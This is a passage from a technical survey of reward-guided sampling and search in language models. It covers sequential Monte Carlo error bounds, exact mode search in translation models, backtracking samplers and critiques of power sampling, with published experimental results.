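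A weaker theorem applies to value functions that are accurate on average under the posterior but may be badly wrong for some prefixes. It requires on the order of H⁵ moves and guarantees only that typical posterior outputs don't become too rare.

### How accurate the scores have to be

Two 2026 papers study when sequential Monte Carlo can work with an imperfect reward model. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) measure the reward model's quality by its Bellman error ε, the largest relative gap between the score of a prefix and the average score of its extensions under the base model. They prove that any sampler that only queries the base model and the scores needs, in the worst case, time that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), where T is the number of reasoning steps.

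If ε is about 1/T, this factor stays below 2 however long the reasoning is. If ε stays at 0.1, the factor is about 570 for 100 steps and 4 × 10²⁷ for 1,000. Zhu and Lu also prove that sequential Monte Carlo runs in polynomial time when ε is of order 1/T. Sampling with a single guided particle has a total variation error of at most 2Tε, so this bound is useful only when ε is small compared with 1/T.

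VGB's theorem can allow the same relative error at any length because it limits the total error of every score, which prevents Bellman errors from compounding without bound. Without that limit, if every score is 10% too high relative to the next, the score at the start can be wrong by a factor of 1.1^T. In the letter example, the Bellman error is about ε/2 at every step, but no score is wrong by more than a factor of 1 + ε. A Bellman error of order 1/T is therefore enough for efficient sampling but not always necessary.

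Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, give a guarantee for sequential Monte Carlo that depends on average errors instead of the worst one. With N particles, the total variation distance from the posterior is at most

√( H² × C_act × (C_χ² + 1) / N )

C_act is the largest factor by which conditioning on success raises the probability of a single step. In the four-program example it is 4, for the step from "loop" to a working program. C_χ² bounds how much the true and estimated distributions of partial outputs differ, as measured by chi-squared divergence. It is zero when the values are exact.

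Both guarantees require impractically many particles. For 100 steps with C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, Golowich and colleagues' bound requires four million particles to ensure a distance of 0.1. Zhu and Lu's requires about 12 million for the same distance if ε = 0.01 and consecutive scores differ by at most a factor of two. These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer particles may be enough in practice. The theorems are more useful for showing how the particle count grows with length and score error.

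Golowich and colleagues also identify computational requirements that better scores can't remove. Standard sequential Monte Carlo draws extensions from the base model without using their values and can only correct the population afterwards, so even with perfect values it needs at least on the order of √H particles, while the token-level sampler needs only one. Their modified algorithm tests each extension by rejection before admitting it, so it also needs only one particle when the values are perfect. When the values are only within a constant factor of the truth, any particle method that doesn't look ahead needs a number of particles that grows with H, though possibly very slowly.

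The main advantage of particles is parallelism. Sequential Monte Carlo takes about H rounds, while VGB takes at least on the order of H² sequential steps. Chains, however, can reach high accuracy with less computation. Zhu and Lu generate complete outputs with a guided sampler and use a Metropolis–Hastings step to decide whether each one replaces the current one. Reducing the distance from the target distribution from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies their bound on computation by 100 for sequential Monte Carlo, but only by about three for this method.

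More accurate sampling does not necessarily produce more correct answers. In Golowich and colleagues' experiments, the quantities in their theorem predicted how close sequential Monte Carlo came to its target. But on mathematics problems, reward models that seemed less accurate as value functions often led to more correct answers.

### Pruning a beam at random

Beam search can also become a sampling method if it discards prefixes at random. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate the total probability of all texts that meet a condition, such as the probability that a model of DNA produces a sequence that translates into a given string of amino acids. With a binary reward for meeting the condition, this total is the base model's success rate.

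Ordinary beam search underestimates the total because it drops prefixes without accounting for their probability. The new method keeps each prefix with a probability proportional to its weight, capped at 1, and divides the weight of each one it keeps by that probability. This leaves each prefix's expected weight unchanged. For example, if a prefix has a 40% chance of being kept, its weight is multiplied by 2.5 when it is kept.

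Suppose four prefixes have weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the beam holds two. Keeping the top two leaves a total weight of 0.7. Random pruning keeps the first prefix every time and one of the others, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second prefix it keeps gets a weight of 0.5, so the total stays at 1. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues prove that repeating this at every step gives an unbiased estimate of the total probability, provided the run always ends.

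Sequential Monte Carlo also gives unbiased estimates of such totals, but it resamples with replacement, so several particles can be copies of the same prefix. Random pruning keeps distinct prefixes. Its estimates had lower variance for the same computation on encyclopedic text, and lower error with the same maximum number of particles on DNA. In the amino-acid task, a beam that kept a fixed share of the probability exceeded a five-minute limit at position 13, while a random version that adjusts its own width reached position 200 in about five seconds.

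The correction also gives a way to measure how much ordinary pruning loses. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used random pruning to repeat a published analysis of reading times. The estimated total surprisal of the text (minus the log of its probability) changed by 106 nats, but the study's conclusions stayed the same.

An unbiased total doesn't guarantee an unbiased sample. In the example with four prefixes, drawing a survivor in proportion to its new weight gives each prefix exactly the right probability, because the total is always 1. If some survivors reach dead ends in later steps, the total varies from run to run, and dividing by it introduces the same finite-sample bias as in sequential Monte Carlo.

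## Exact search in translation models and the quality of the most likely output

When a search for a model's most likely output (its mode) returns a bad text, either the search missed the mode or the mode itself is bad. Beam search results don't show which, because beam search may not find the mode. A few studies have ruled out the first case by searching exactly. Most of them used machine translation models and no reward, so their results are about the base model's mode. One also searched for the most likely output that meets a condition, which is closer to the goal of reward-guided search.

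### Searching translation models exactly

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token translations than atoms in the observable universe. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, still found the model's most probable translation of every sentence in a standard test set. Their algorithm starts with the translation that beam search returns, then explores the tree of possible translations one branch at a time. It abandons any prefix that is already less probable than the most probable complete translation found so far, because adding tokens can never raise a text's probability. When no branches remain, the most probable translation found is the model's most probable overall.

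The test set had 2,169 English sentences to translate into German. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one.

| Decoder | BLEU | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most likely translation was empty, consisting only of the end-of-text token, for more than half of the sentences and almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. For three other translation models, including a highly optimised competition entry, it was empty for between 26% and 48% of sentences.

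*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example that shows why searches with narrow beams had missed this. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the paper's model gives the empty translation a probability of about 1 in 2,700 and the best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", about 1 in 15,000. A beam search of width ten keeps the empty translation only if the end-of-sentence token is among the ten most probable first tokens, and at 0.04% it normally isn't. The full translation becomes less probable than the empty one only at a later step, after the beam has dropped the empty one.

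Wider beams keep more of the short translations, so they find outputs with higher probability but lower BLEU scores. A beam width of 100 still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences.

Stahlberg and Byrne then required translations to be at least a quarter of the source sentence's length. This ruled out empty translations, but many of the most likely translations were still much too short. When they fixed the length to that of the beam-search translation, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 on the 48% of sentences they could test. Fixing it to the length of the human translation raised the score to 37.9. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the models fail to account for whether a translation conveys the source's content. Their length experiments also support the milder conclusion that the most likely translation of the right length is about as good as the one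 beam search finds.

### Samples from the same kind of model

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the main problem was returning the mode. They compared beam-search outputs with random draws from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, but didn't compute exact modes. The draws were close to human translations in length and reasonably close in their use of words and word pairs. Beam-search translations were usually too short and matched the training data less well.

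They also found that the models spread their probability thinly. On news text, the distinct translations among 1,000 draws accounted for 7% to 9% of the total probability for English and German. For Nepali and Sinhala, where the models had little training data, they accounted for less than 1%, and the draws included the beam-search translation for only 5% to 8% of sentences. Empty translations were rare in every setting. Most sets of 1,000 draws contained none, and the rest contained 1.2 on average.

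Eikema and Aziz concluded that the mode, the single most likely translation, has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. They proposed drawing several translations from the model and choosing the one that agrees best with the others. Single draws did worse than beam search on their test sets, averaging 22.4 against 28.6 on METEOR, which measures similarity to a human translation. The best of 30 draws, selected by comparing each with the human translation, scored 32.0.

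### How a rare output becomes the mode

A distribution can produce good samples even when its most likely output is terrible. Suppose a sentence has 10,000 good translations that share 99.9% of the probability equally, and the empty translation has the remaining 0.1%. Each good translation has a probability of about 0.01%, so the empty one is ten times as likely as any of them. Exact search therefore always returns the empty translation, although a sampler would return it only once in a thousand draws on average.

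Yoshida and colleagues give a general rule. If N good outputs split a probability of 1 − ε equally and M bad outputs split the remaining ε equally, the most likely output is bad when ε exceeds M/(M + N). With 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, the threshold is one third. But the abstract of a scientific paper might involve a hundred independent choices between two wordings, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ good versions. With 10 bad outputs, the threshold is then about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, the most likely output of a model that learned the data perfectly would be bad.

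If this explanation is right, the problem should depend on how many good answers a task allows. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, tested this by training the same architecture to translate and to correct grammar. A sentence usually has few good corrections, and the grammar model gave its most likely output, the mode, an average probability of 40%. Beam search always found the mode at widths above 10, and wider beams did not reduce quality. In translation, BLEU peaked at a width of 4 and then fell sharply, and a width of 500 still missed the mode for more than a fifth of sentences.

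Bad training data also accounts for the empty translations of long sentences. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation falls as the source gets longer, but much more slowly than the probability of any one good translation. Bad modes can have other causes, though. Their story-writing model had clean training data but still gave the empty continuation a probability of about 1 in 2,000, which they attribute to fine-tuning not fully replacing the original model's behavior.

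Sampling has the opposite weakness. If a model misspells each word of a 100-word story with probability 0.1, the most likely output has no misspellings, but almost every sample does, just as almost every sequence of flips of the biased coin described earlier includes tails.

### The most likely output of a given length

If a few bad outputs are more probable than any of the many good ones, ruling out the bad ones should produce a good mode. Yoshida and colleagues tested this after finding the unconditional modes of five models. These included Alpaca and Guanaco, which are versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions.

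| Model | Task | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | Last sentence of a short story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Following instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | Following instructions | 7.7% |

Excluding the empty output wouldn't be enough to fix the LLaMA models' most likely outputs. LLaMA's most likely output often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of 1,000 prompts. When LLaMA's most likely output wasn't empty, it usually answered a factual question that has only one correct answer, as the explanation predicts.

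Yoshida and colleagues then used exact search to find the translation and story models' most likely output of a given length, up to 12 tokens. The length requirement is a binary reward that is 1 for outputs of that length, so the result is the mode of the success-conditioned distribution, with no error from the search or the checker.

These conditional modes were nearly always fluent and relevant when the required length was long enough for a full sentence. In a random sample of 30 conditional modes from the story model, all were grammatical and fitted the story. In translation, the average score on BLEURT, a learned measure of quality, rose from 27.7 for unconditional modes to 47.9 for conditional modes of 12 tokens.

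Fluent translations can still be wrong. For a Chinese source meaning "Leave your parents to me", the most likely 10-token translation is "Leave it to me to trust my parents." Length is also a very weak condition, and 12 tokens is short. The experiment shows that the most likely outputs aren't inherently bad, but it doesn't show that, among outputs that pass a harder test such as a proof checker, the most likely one is better than a random draw.

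Exact search took too much computation for longer translations, so Yoshida and colleagues used a beam search guided by a classifier that predicts the remaining length. It ranks prefixes by the same estimate of the joint score that FUDGE uses for sampling. The baseline was a beam search that couldn't end before the target length. With a beam width of 5 and the human translation's length as the target, the guided search found the more probable translation 62.5% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the baseline. BLEURT rose from 59.9 to 63.9, while BLEU hardly changed.

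### A reward model as the condition

The last experiment in *MAP's not dead yet* uses a learned reward. Yoshida and colleagues generated answers to 14,000 instructions with LLaMA-7B and labelled an answer good if it was non-empty and a reward model scored it above a fixed threshold. Only 17.6% of the answers met both conditions. They trained a classifier to predict this label from unfinished answers and used it to guide a beam search of width 5 on 248 new instructions.

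Human raters preferred the guided answers 55.0% of the time and those from ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. The reward model scored the guided answer higher 64.9% of the time and the ordinary one higher 18.1% of the time. This wider margin could mean that part of the gain is specific to the reward model, although human raters may simply be noisier. When ordinary beam search returned some text, the guided answer still had the higher reward 59.9% of the time and the ordinary one 19% of the time, so the gain didn't come only from avoiding empty answers.

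This was an approximate search, so its outputs may be far from the conditional mode. Yoshida and colleagues used the reward model only to sort answers into good and bad, and didn't increase the optimisation pressure to see whether quality eventually fell. They didn't compare the search with a sampler that used the same classifier either. The result is therefore weak evidence about over-optimisation and the choice between search and posterior sampling.

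Searching for the most probable output can select a bad output that sampling would rarely return. Suppose 10,000 correct programs share 29.9% of the base model's probability equally, and a program that just stores the expected test answers has 0.1%. Conditioning on passing the tests removes only the programs that fail them. If all of these programs pass, the one with stored answers remains and is about 33 times as probable as any one correct program. A posterior sampler returns it once in 300 draws on average, while a perfect search for the posterior's mode always returns it.

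### Modes of current models

There appears to be no published exact search of current instruction-tuned models, so it is unknown how often their modes are empty. In 2023, instruction tuning reduced the average probability of an empty answer from about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA-7B to 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco. But longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities, which makes it easier for a bad answer to be the mode. If the most likely thousand-token answer has an average token probability of 0.95, its total probability is about 5 × 10⁻²³. Any bad answer more probable than that would beat it, even a bad answer that no user would ever see in a sample.

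Recent work has instead tested whether more probable outputs are better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, drew 50 answers per prompt and returned the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than greedy decoding. It is a much more limited search than finding the mode, which they show is NP-hard in the worst case. An empty answer as rare as Guanaco's would appear among the 50 draws for only about one in 8,000 prompts, so limited sampling avoids rare bad modes, much as narrow beams did in 2019.

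Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, studied Qwen and Olmo models of up to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Across questions, high-probability answers were usually more likely to be correct, especially for instruction-tuned models. Among 32 answers to the same question, though, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero, except on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, where it was positive. A decoder chooses among answers to one question, so the second comparison matters more for search. The correlation tended to be higher on questions the model usually got right, where there is less to gain. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested three 7-billion-parameter models and found that beam search guided by the model's own probabilities gave no benefit at any width.

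Power sampling is a softer way to favour probable outputs. It raises every output's probability to a power α and renormalises, which gives the tilted distribution with log π_ref as the reward and α = 1 + 1/β. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the most likely output. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that power sampling made base models reason about as well as models trained with reinforcement learning. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that the usual samplers don't converge to this distribution and act as likelihood-guided searches instead. In its experiments, training models to match the distribution faithfully gave modest gains that varied by model and were no larger than those from best-of-n, and output lengths sometimes degenerated.

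In translation, the results still depend on the model and the language. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) found that roughly half of the languages it studied gained from widening the beam to 7. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) trained translation models so that more probable translations also had higher estimated quality. Training on about 2,000 examples per language direction was enough to improve translation substantially and make searching for the most likely translation more effective.

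## How close samplers come to their target

Testing a sampler means comparing its outputs with the intended distribution, because a decoder that always returns the same correct answer scores as well on a benchmark as an exact posterior sampler. The comparison is easiest when outputs are short enough to list every possible one, or when rejection sampling can supply exact draws.

### Backtracking against token-level sampling

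Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB, their random walk that can delete tokens, with the token-level sampler, which can only add them. Both samplers used the same learned values. In most tests, both samplers also used the true reward for complete outputs, so they returned only successful outputs and could differ only in how often they returned each one.

The simplest test used the earlier letter example, in which random strings of a, b and c succeed if they contain no c. Rohatgi and colleagues trained small value networks on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 random strings, for lengths from 5 to 10. They drew ten outputs for every string in the posterior to estimate the KL divergence. VGB came closer to the posterior than the token-level sampler, and its advantage grew with string length.

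Longer strings also make the values harder to learn. Only 1.7% of random ten-letter strings succeed, so a training set of 500 contains about nine successes. With ten draws per string, even a perfect sampler would have an estimated divergence of about 0.05 nats, because some strings turn up more often than others by chance. The difference between the two samplers' divergences is therefore more informative than either divergence alone.

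The number of steps VGB took grew roughly with the square of the length when the networks had plenty of training data, as the theory predicts, but could grow considerably faster when they had little.

Backtracking saved time in one artificial task. The base model writes blocks of four or five bits, and the last bit of each block is 1 if the earlier bits contain an odd number of 1s. A string succeeds if every block ends in 0. Whether a count is odd or even is hard for neural networks to learn, so the learned values identified a bad block only after its last bit. A token-level sampler using these values gets each block right half the time, and a whole ten-block string right about once in a thousand tries. VGB can delete the bad block and try again. At this stage of training, it found successful strings in less time than the token-level sampler, with a larger advantage on longer strings.

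### Bracket strings

For the next test, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small Transformer on strings of 32 correctly matched brackets, with square brackets four times as common as round ones. Given an opening of sixteen round brackets, which was unlike most of its training data, the model completed the string correctly only 2.8% of the time. The researchers then drew 3,000 completions with each decoder. No decoder could use the true reward, so all of them could make mistakes.

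| Decoder | Steps per output | Correct | Distinct correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-level sampler | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each token | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |

Taking the highest-value token among 32 candidates is close to value-greedy decoding. It was about as accurate as VGB, but its correct outputs were all the same string, whereas VGB produced 137 different correct strings.

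VGB's advantage over the token-level sampler is less clear. VGB took 23 times as many steps, and someone with a checker could instead rerun the token-level sampler until it produced a correct string, which would take about 29 steps on average. VGB's higher accuracy is therefore most useful when nothing can check the finished output. The counts of distinct outputs are weak evidence of which sampler is more varied, because VGB produced about 2,800 correct outputs and the token-level sampler about 1,740, so VGB had more chances to find new ones.

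In a second bracket experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues measured the distribution more directly. For twelve openings that the base model completed correctly between 1% and 10% of the time, they recorded where each sampler placed its opening brackets. They compared these histograms with one from 10,000 exact posterior draws, obtained by rejection sampling. Both samplers could now use the true reward. With fully trained values, VGB had the smaller error for all twelve openings, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39 for the token-level sampler.

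VGB needed 416 steps per output on average, while rejection sampling needed 604 and gave exact draws from the target. Rejection sampling took fewer steps for two of the twelve openings. At these success rates, VGB saves about a third of the computation but introduces some error. The saving should grow as success becomes rarer.

Adding momentum to VGB makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. This version was about five times as fast as plain VGB in the first experiment, but in the second its error was about the same as the token-level sampler's. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest there may be a basic trade-off between speed and closeness to the posterior.

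For one opening, the token-level sampler most often made its first fatal error at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 tokens, and the learned values dropped soon afterwards. Backtracking can therefore help well before the end of the text.

### Python tests and a forbidden letter

In the third test, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose language model, wrote a test for a Python function that appends an item to a list, and a parser checked whether the test was valid. Rohatgi and colleagues compared 1,000 valid tests from each sampler with posterior draws. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for the token-level sampler, a difference of about twice its standard error. The token-level sampler had a slightly lower error for the types of object in the lists, but the difference was within the standard error. The share of distinct lists was 37.4% for VGB and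 37.0% for the token-level sampler, and the posterior was more diverse than both.

How the value network represents the text also matters. VGB produced valid tests more often than the token-level sampler when the network's input was the average of the model's internal states over the text so far. This advantage disappeared when the input was only the last token's state.

The last test used no trained values. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed unaided in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. The token-level sampler excluded every token containing an "e", a common method called locally constrained decoding. One of its outputs describes someone who "wants to buy two hamburgars". The rule allows the start of "hamburgers" and blocks only the later token with the "e", which the sampler avoided by misspelling the word. VGB can go back and choose a different word. GPT-4o-mini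 judged VGB's texts more coherent more often than not, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities. These measures are only indirect evidence of closeness to the posterior, but the test shows what the distortion looks like in ordinary text.

### Bounding the divergence for longer texts

Zhao and colleagues had already developed a more general measure in 2024, alongside their work on twisted sequential Monte Carlo. It uses the earlier identity KL(q ‖ p_β) = log Z − J(q)/β. If one can calculate the probability of each output under q, samples from q give an estimate of J(q), leaving only log Z unknown. An ordinary particle filter gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average, so the logarithm of the estimate is too low on average. A filter whose particles include one exact draw from the target gives a logarithm that is too high on average. The two runs together bound log Z and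 therefore the divergence.

Zhao and colleagues applied these bounds to several tasks, including generating rare harmful text and filling in missing text. The upper bound requires an exact draw from the target, which is hard to obtain when success is rare. Filling in missing text avoids this problem because the experimenter can have the base model write a whole passage and then hide part of it. The hidden part is an exact draw from the target, given the rest of the passage.

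### Power sampling

The most detailed evidence that samplers can fail to sample comes from power sampling, which Karan and Du introduced in *Reasoning with Sampling* and which uses no external reward. As noted earlier, its target π_α is the base distribution raised to a power α and renormalised. This is the KL-regularised optimum when the reward is the model's own log-likelihood, because the tilted distribution is then proportional to

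π_ref(y) × exp(log π_ref(y)/β) = π_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β),

so α = 1 + 1/β. Karan and Du's usual choice of α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3.

Low-temperature sampling is similar to sampling from the power distribution, but it raises the probability of each next token to the power α separately. Suppose the base model starts with token a 40% of the time and token b 60% of the time. After a there is only one continuation, and after b there are two equally likely ones, so the three complete outputs have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. At α = 4, the power distribution starts with a 61% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is larger than 2 × 0.3⁴. Low-temperature sampling weights a by 0.4⁴ and b by 0.6⁴, so it starts with a only 16% of the time.

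Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as one extra factor for each token:

π_α(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s)^α × ζ(s, a)

Here ζ(s, a) is the sum of the probabilities of every possible continuation after a, each raised to the power α. In the example it is 1 after a and 2 × 0.5⁴ = 1/8 after b. This is the exact token rule for guided decoding again, with the value function written in terms of the model's own probabilities.

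Karan and Du sample with a Metropolis–Hastings chain that rewrites the end of the text, much as QAlign does. They extend the text in blocks of 192 tokens and run ten steps of the chain after each one. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, this method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%. Low-temperature sampling reached 69.0%, and the same model reached 78.5% after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

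Karan and Du's evidence that the chain approximates its target was indirect. The outputs became more probable under the base model, and accuracy rose as the number of steps increased to ten. Accuracy changed little for α above 2, which they interpret as robustness. But a procedure that prefers probable outputs regardless of α would produce the same pattern.

### Three samplers that behave like searches

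In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss examined Karan and Du's chain and two later samplers at realistic budgets and concluded that power samplers act as likelihood-guided searches.

The chain ran for 400 steps, and its decisions were compared with those of a hill-climber, which accepts or rejects a proposal based only on its probability under the target, ignoring how likely the chain was to propose it. As α increased, the difference between the two shrank, and the chain got stuck at high-probability outputs. Two versions of a block often differ by tens of nats in log-probability, so the decision is almost certain whether α multiplies that gap by 1.5 or by 4. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a correct sampler for a sharply peaked target would also spend most of its time near the peaks.

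Ji and colleagues replace the chain with estimates of ζ, each an average over sampled continuations, which cuts the time per answer more than tenfold. They prove that a statistical correction makes the bias shrink in proportion to 1/M², where M is the number of continuations. Talwar and colleagues reply that a realistic M is too small because the terms in the average vary so much. At α = 4, a continuation that is 10 nats more probable than another contributes e³⁰, or about 10¹³, times as much. The average then depends almost entirely on the most probable continuation in the sample, and the method favours whichever token led to it. This objection follows from the formula, but Talwar and colleagues give no measurements to support it.

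They did measure the third sampler, Power-SMC, which uses sequential Monte Carlo. A standard way to check a population of K particles is its effective sample size:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_K)² / (w₁² + … + w_K²)

Here the w's are the particles' weights. If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is K. If one of 64 particles has half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 3.9.

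With 64 particles and α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens. The sampler then resampled, and the effective sample size began to fall again. By the end of the text, the particles had only 6 distinct prefixes among them.

This happens so quickly because, when the sampler proposes tokens at low temperature, it multiplies each particle's weight at every step by the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power α. With α = 4, this factor is 1 when the base model is certain of the next token and 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1/8, when it is evenly split between two tokens. A particle that passes through ten more such splits than another therefore ends up with about a billionth of the other's weight.

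Shared ancestry within a run doesn't prove that the sampler is biased, because taking one output from each of many separate runs might still give a good spread. A stronger sign of bias comes from one MATH500 problem, the only one compared. The log-likelihoods of Power-SMC's outputs stayed in the same narrow band at α = 1.5, 2 and 4, although the target distribution shifts toward more probable outputs as α increases.

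### How much of the gain comes from selection

Talwar and colleagues tested whether the gain required sampling at all by building a simple alternative. It generates 16 texts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them to refill the population. This is effectively a beam search on likelihood with sampled extensions. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The last row for each model shows results for a version trained toward the power distribution.

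| Model | Method | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| | Low temperature | 63.1% | 31.4% |
| | Power-SMC | 70.6% | 31.9% |
| | Repeated selection | 70.0% | 29.7% |
| | Trained toward the target | collapsed | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary sampling | 73.1% | 35.9% |
| | Low temperature | 75.4% | 35.1% |
| | Power-SMC | 76.9% | 35.8% |
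| | Repeated selection | 76.9% | 32.6% |
| | Trained toward the target | 78.4% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 38.9% | 29.1% |
| | Low temperature | 41.7% | 29.4% |
| | Power-SMC | 46.6% | 28.0% |
| | Repeated selection | 45.6% | 26.5% |
| | Trained toward the target | 43.6% | 29.2% |

On MATH500, repeated selection matched Power-SMC to within a percentage point for all three models. On GPQA it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower, but there Power-SMC gained less than a point over low-temperature sampling on the two Qwen models and scored below it on Phi. GPQA has only 198 questions, so gaps of this size may be due to chance. For mathematics, at least, the improvement doesn't depend on drawing from the power distribution. The similar accuracy and the collapse of Power-SMC's particles together make selection the most plausible explanation of how it works, though similar accuracy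 alone wouldn't show this.

### Training a model toward the target

A better sampler might still have done better than selection. Talwar and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each model to match the power distribution directly. Their training loss is

E_q[log q(y) − α log π_ref(y)] = KL(q ‖ π_α) − log Z_α,

where q is the model in training and Z_α is the constant that normalises the power distribution. Z_α doesn't depend on q, so any fall in the loss is an equal fall in the divergence. The loss can therefore show progress toward the target, though not the remaining distance, because Z_α is unknown.

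The method generates text at temperature 1/α throughout, so the fine-tuning only has to supply the factor ζ, which low-temperature sampling leaves out. Talwar and colleagues raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4, training for 200 steps at each stage. The trained model's outputs became more probable under the base model as α increased, as they should, but Power-SMC's outputs did not.

After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved to 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best scores of any method Talwar and colleagues tried on that model. The trained Phi model did worse on MATH500 than Power-SMC. The Qwen base model collapsed into answers that were far too short, and they report no accuracy for it.

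This is the empty-translation problem in a new setting. Suppose a model stops almost immediately with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise writes one of 10²⁰ equally likely good answers. Ordinary sampling returns the short answer once in 10,000 draws. At α = 1.5, the short answer has weight 10⁻⁶ and all the good answers together have weight 10⁻¹⁰, so an exact power sampler would return the short answer 9,999 times in 10,000. At α = 4, it would practically never return anything else. Power-SMC and the selection methods avoided this collapse because they didn't reach the target. Talwar and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned models held up better because they had learned in training how long an answer should be.

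### Collapse with external rewards

Power sampling's failures don't transfer directly to samplers that use a checker. Power sampling's reward is a sum of log-probabilities over the whole text, so the difference in reward between two outputs tends to grow with length and can reach hundreds of nats. With a binary reward and exact values, the weights along any successful output multiply to 1/s, where s is the base model's success rate. At a success rate of 0.1%, the log of this product is 6.9 nats, regardless of the text's length. Power sampling's target may also strongly favour a short answer that fails the check, which conditioning on success would exclude.

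The experiments show that a sampler can improve accuracy without approximating its target, and that particles collapse when their weights vary too much. Errors in a learned reward model can cause this variation.

*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in Puri and colleagues' particle filter for mathematics. On 128 MATH500 problems, a process reward model's scores for 1,000-token partial solutions were consistently higher than the rate at which the base model went on to finish correctly. This overconfidence early in a solution, when little evidence is available, lets a few particles take over the population. Across runs on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, accuracy tended to be higher when the effective sample size was larger.

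During the first half of the solution, Entropic Particle Filtering makes the weights more equal when the effective sample size falls to half the number of particles or less. If the weights were the exponentials of scores between 0 and 1, the effective sample size could never fall below 78% of the number of particles at a single step, so the scores are presumably rescaled to a wider range first.

Averaged over budgets of 2 to 32 particles, the remedy raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025 from 19.8% to 25.1%. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 21.6% to 21.0%. Neither result shows that the filter came closer to its target. Making the weights more equal changes the distribution the filter approximates unless a later step restores the original weights, and the published weight formula includes no such correction. The method also ends with a search, because it returns the highest-scoring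 solution.

Resampling can also hurt when the value estimate ranks the particles badly. *LatticeSMC* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2026) steered a model that generates dance movements for music in four five-second chunks. One reward compares each chunk with the chunk two places earlier, so it gives no information until the third chunk. The table shows the average reward for a single draw from 32 particles.

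| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.718 |
| Weighting complete sequences only | 0.895 |
| Resampling with a learned value estimate | 0.871 |
| Resampling on the reward earned so far | 0.924 |

The last three methods target the same kind of tilted distribution and should agree if they use the same β and enough particles. Resampling with the learned estimate did worse than not resampling during generation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the gap is small and the 95% interval for the base model's average runs from 0.63 to 0.80. When the reward depended only on how well each chunk matched the beat, resampling with the learned estimate and resampling with the reward earned so far both scored 0.385.

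Wang and colleagues explain that looking ahead helps only if the estimate can predict differences in future reward among the particles in one population. Those particles all share the same piece of music. An estimate could accurately predict which pieces lead to high rewards but not which of 32 dances to one piece will turn out best. Resampling would then discard particles more or less at random. A process reward model could have the same weakness if it has learned which mathematics problems are easy but not which of several attempts at one problem will succeed.

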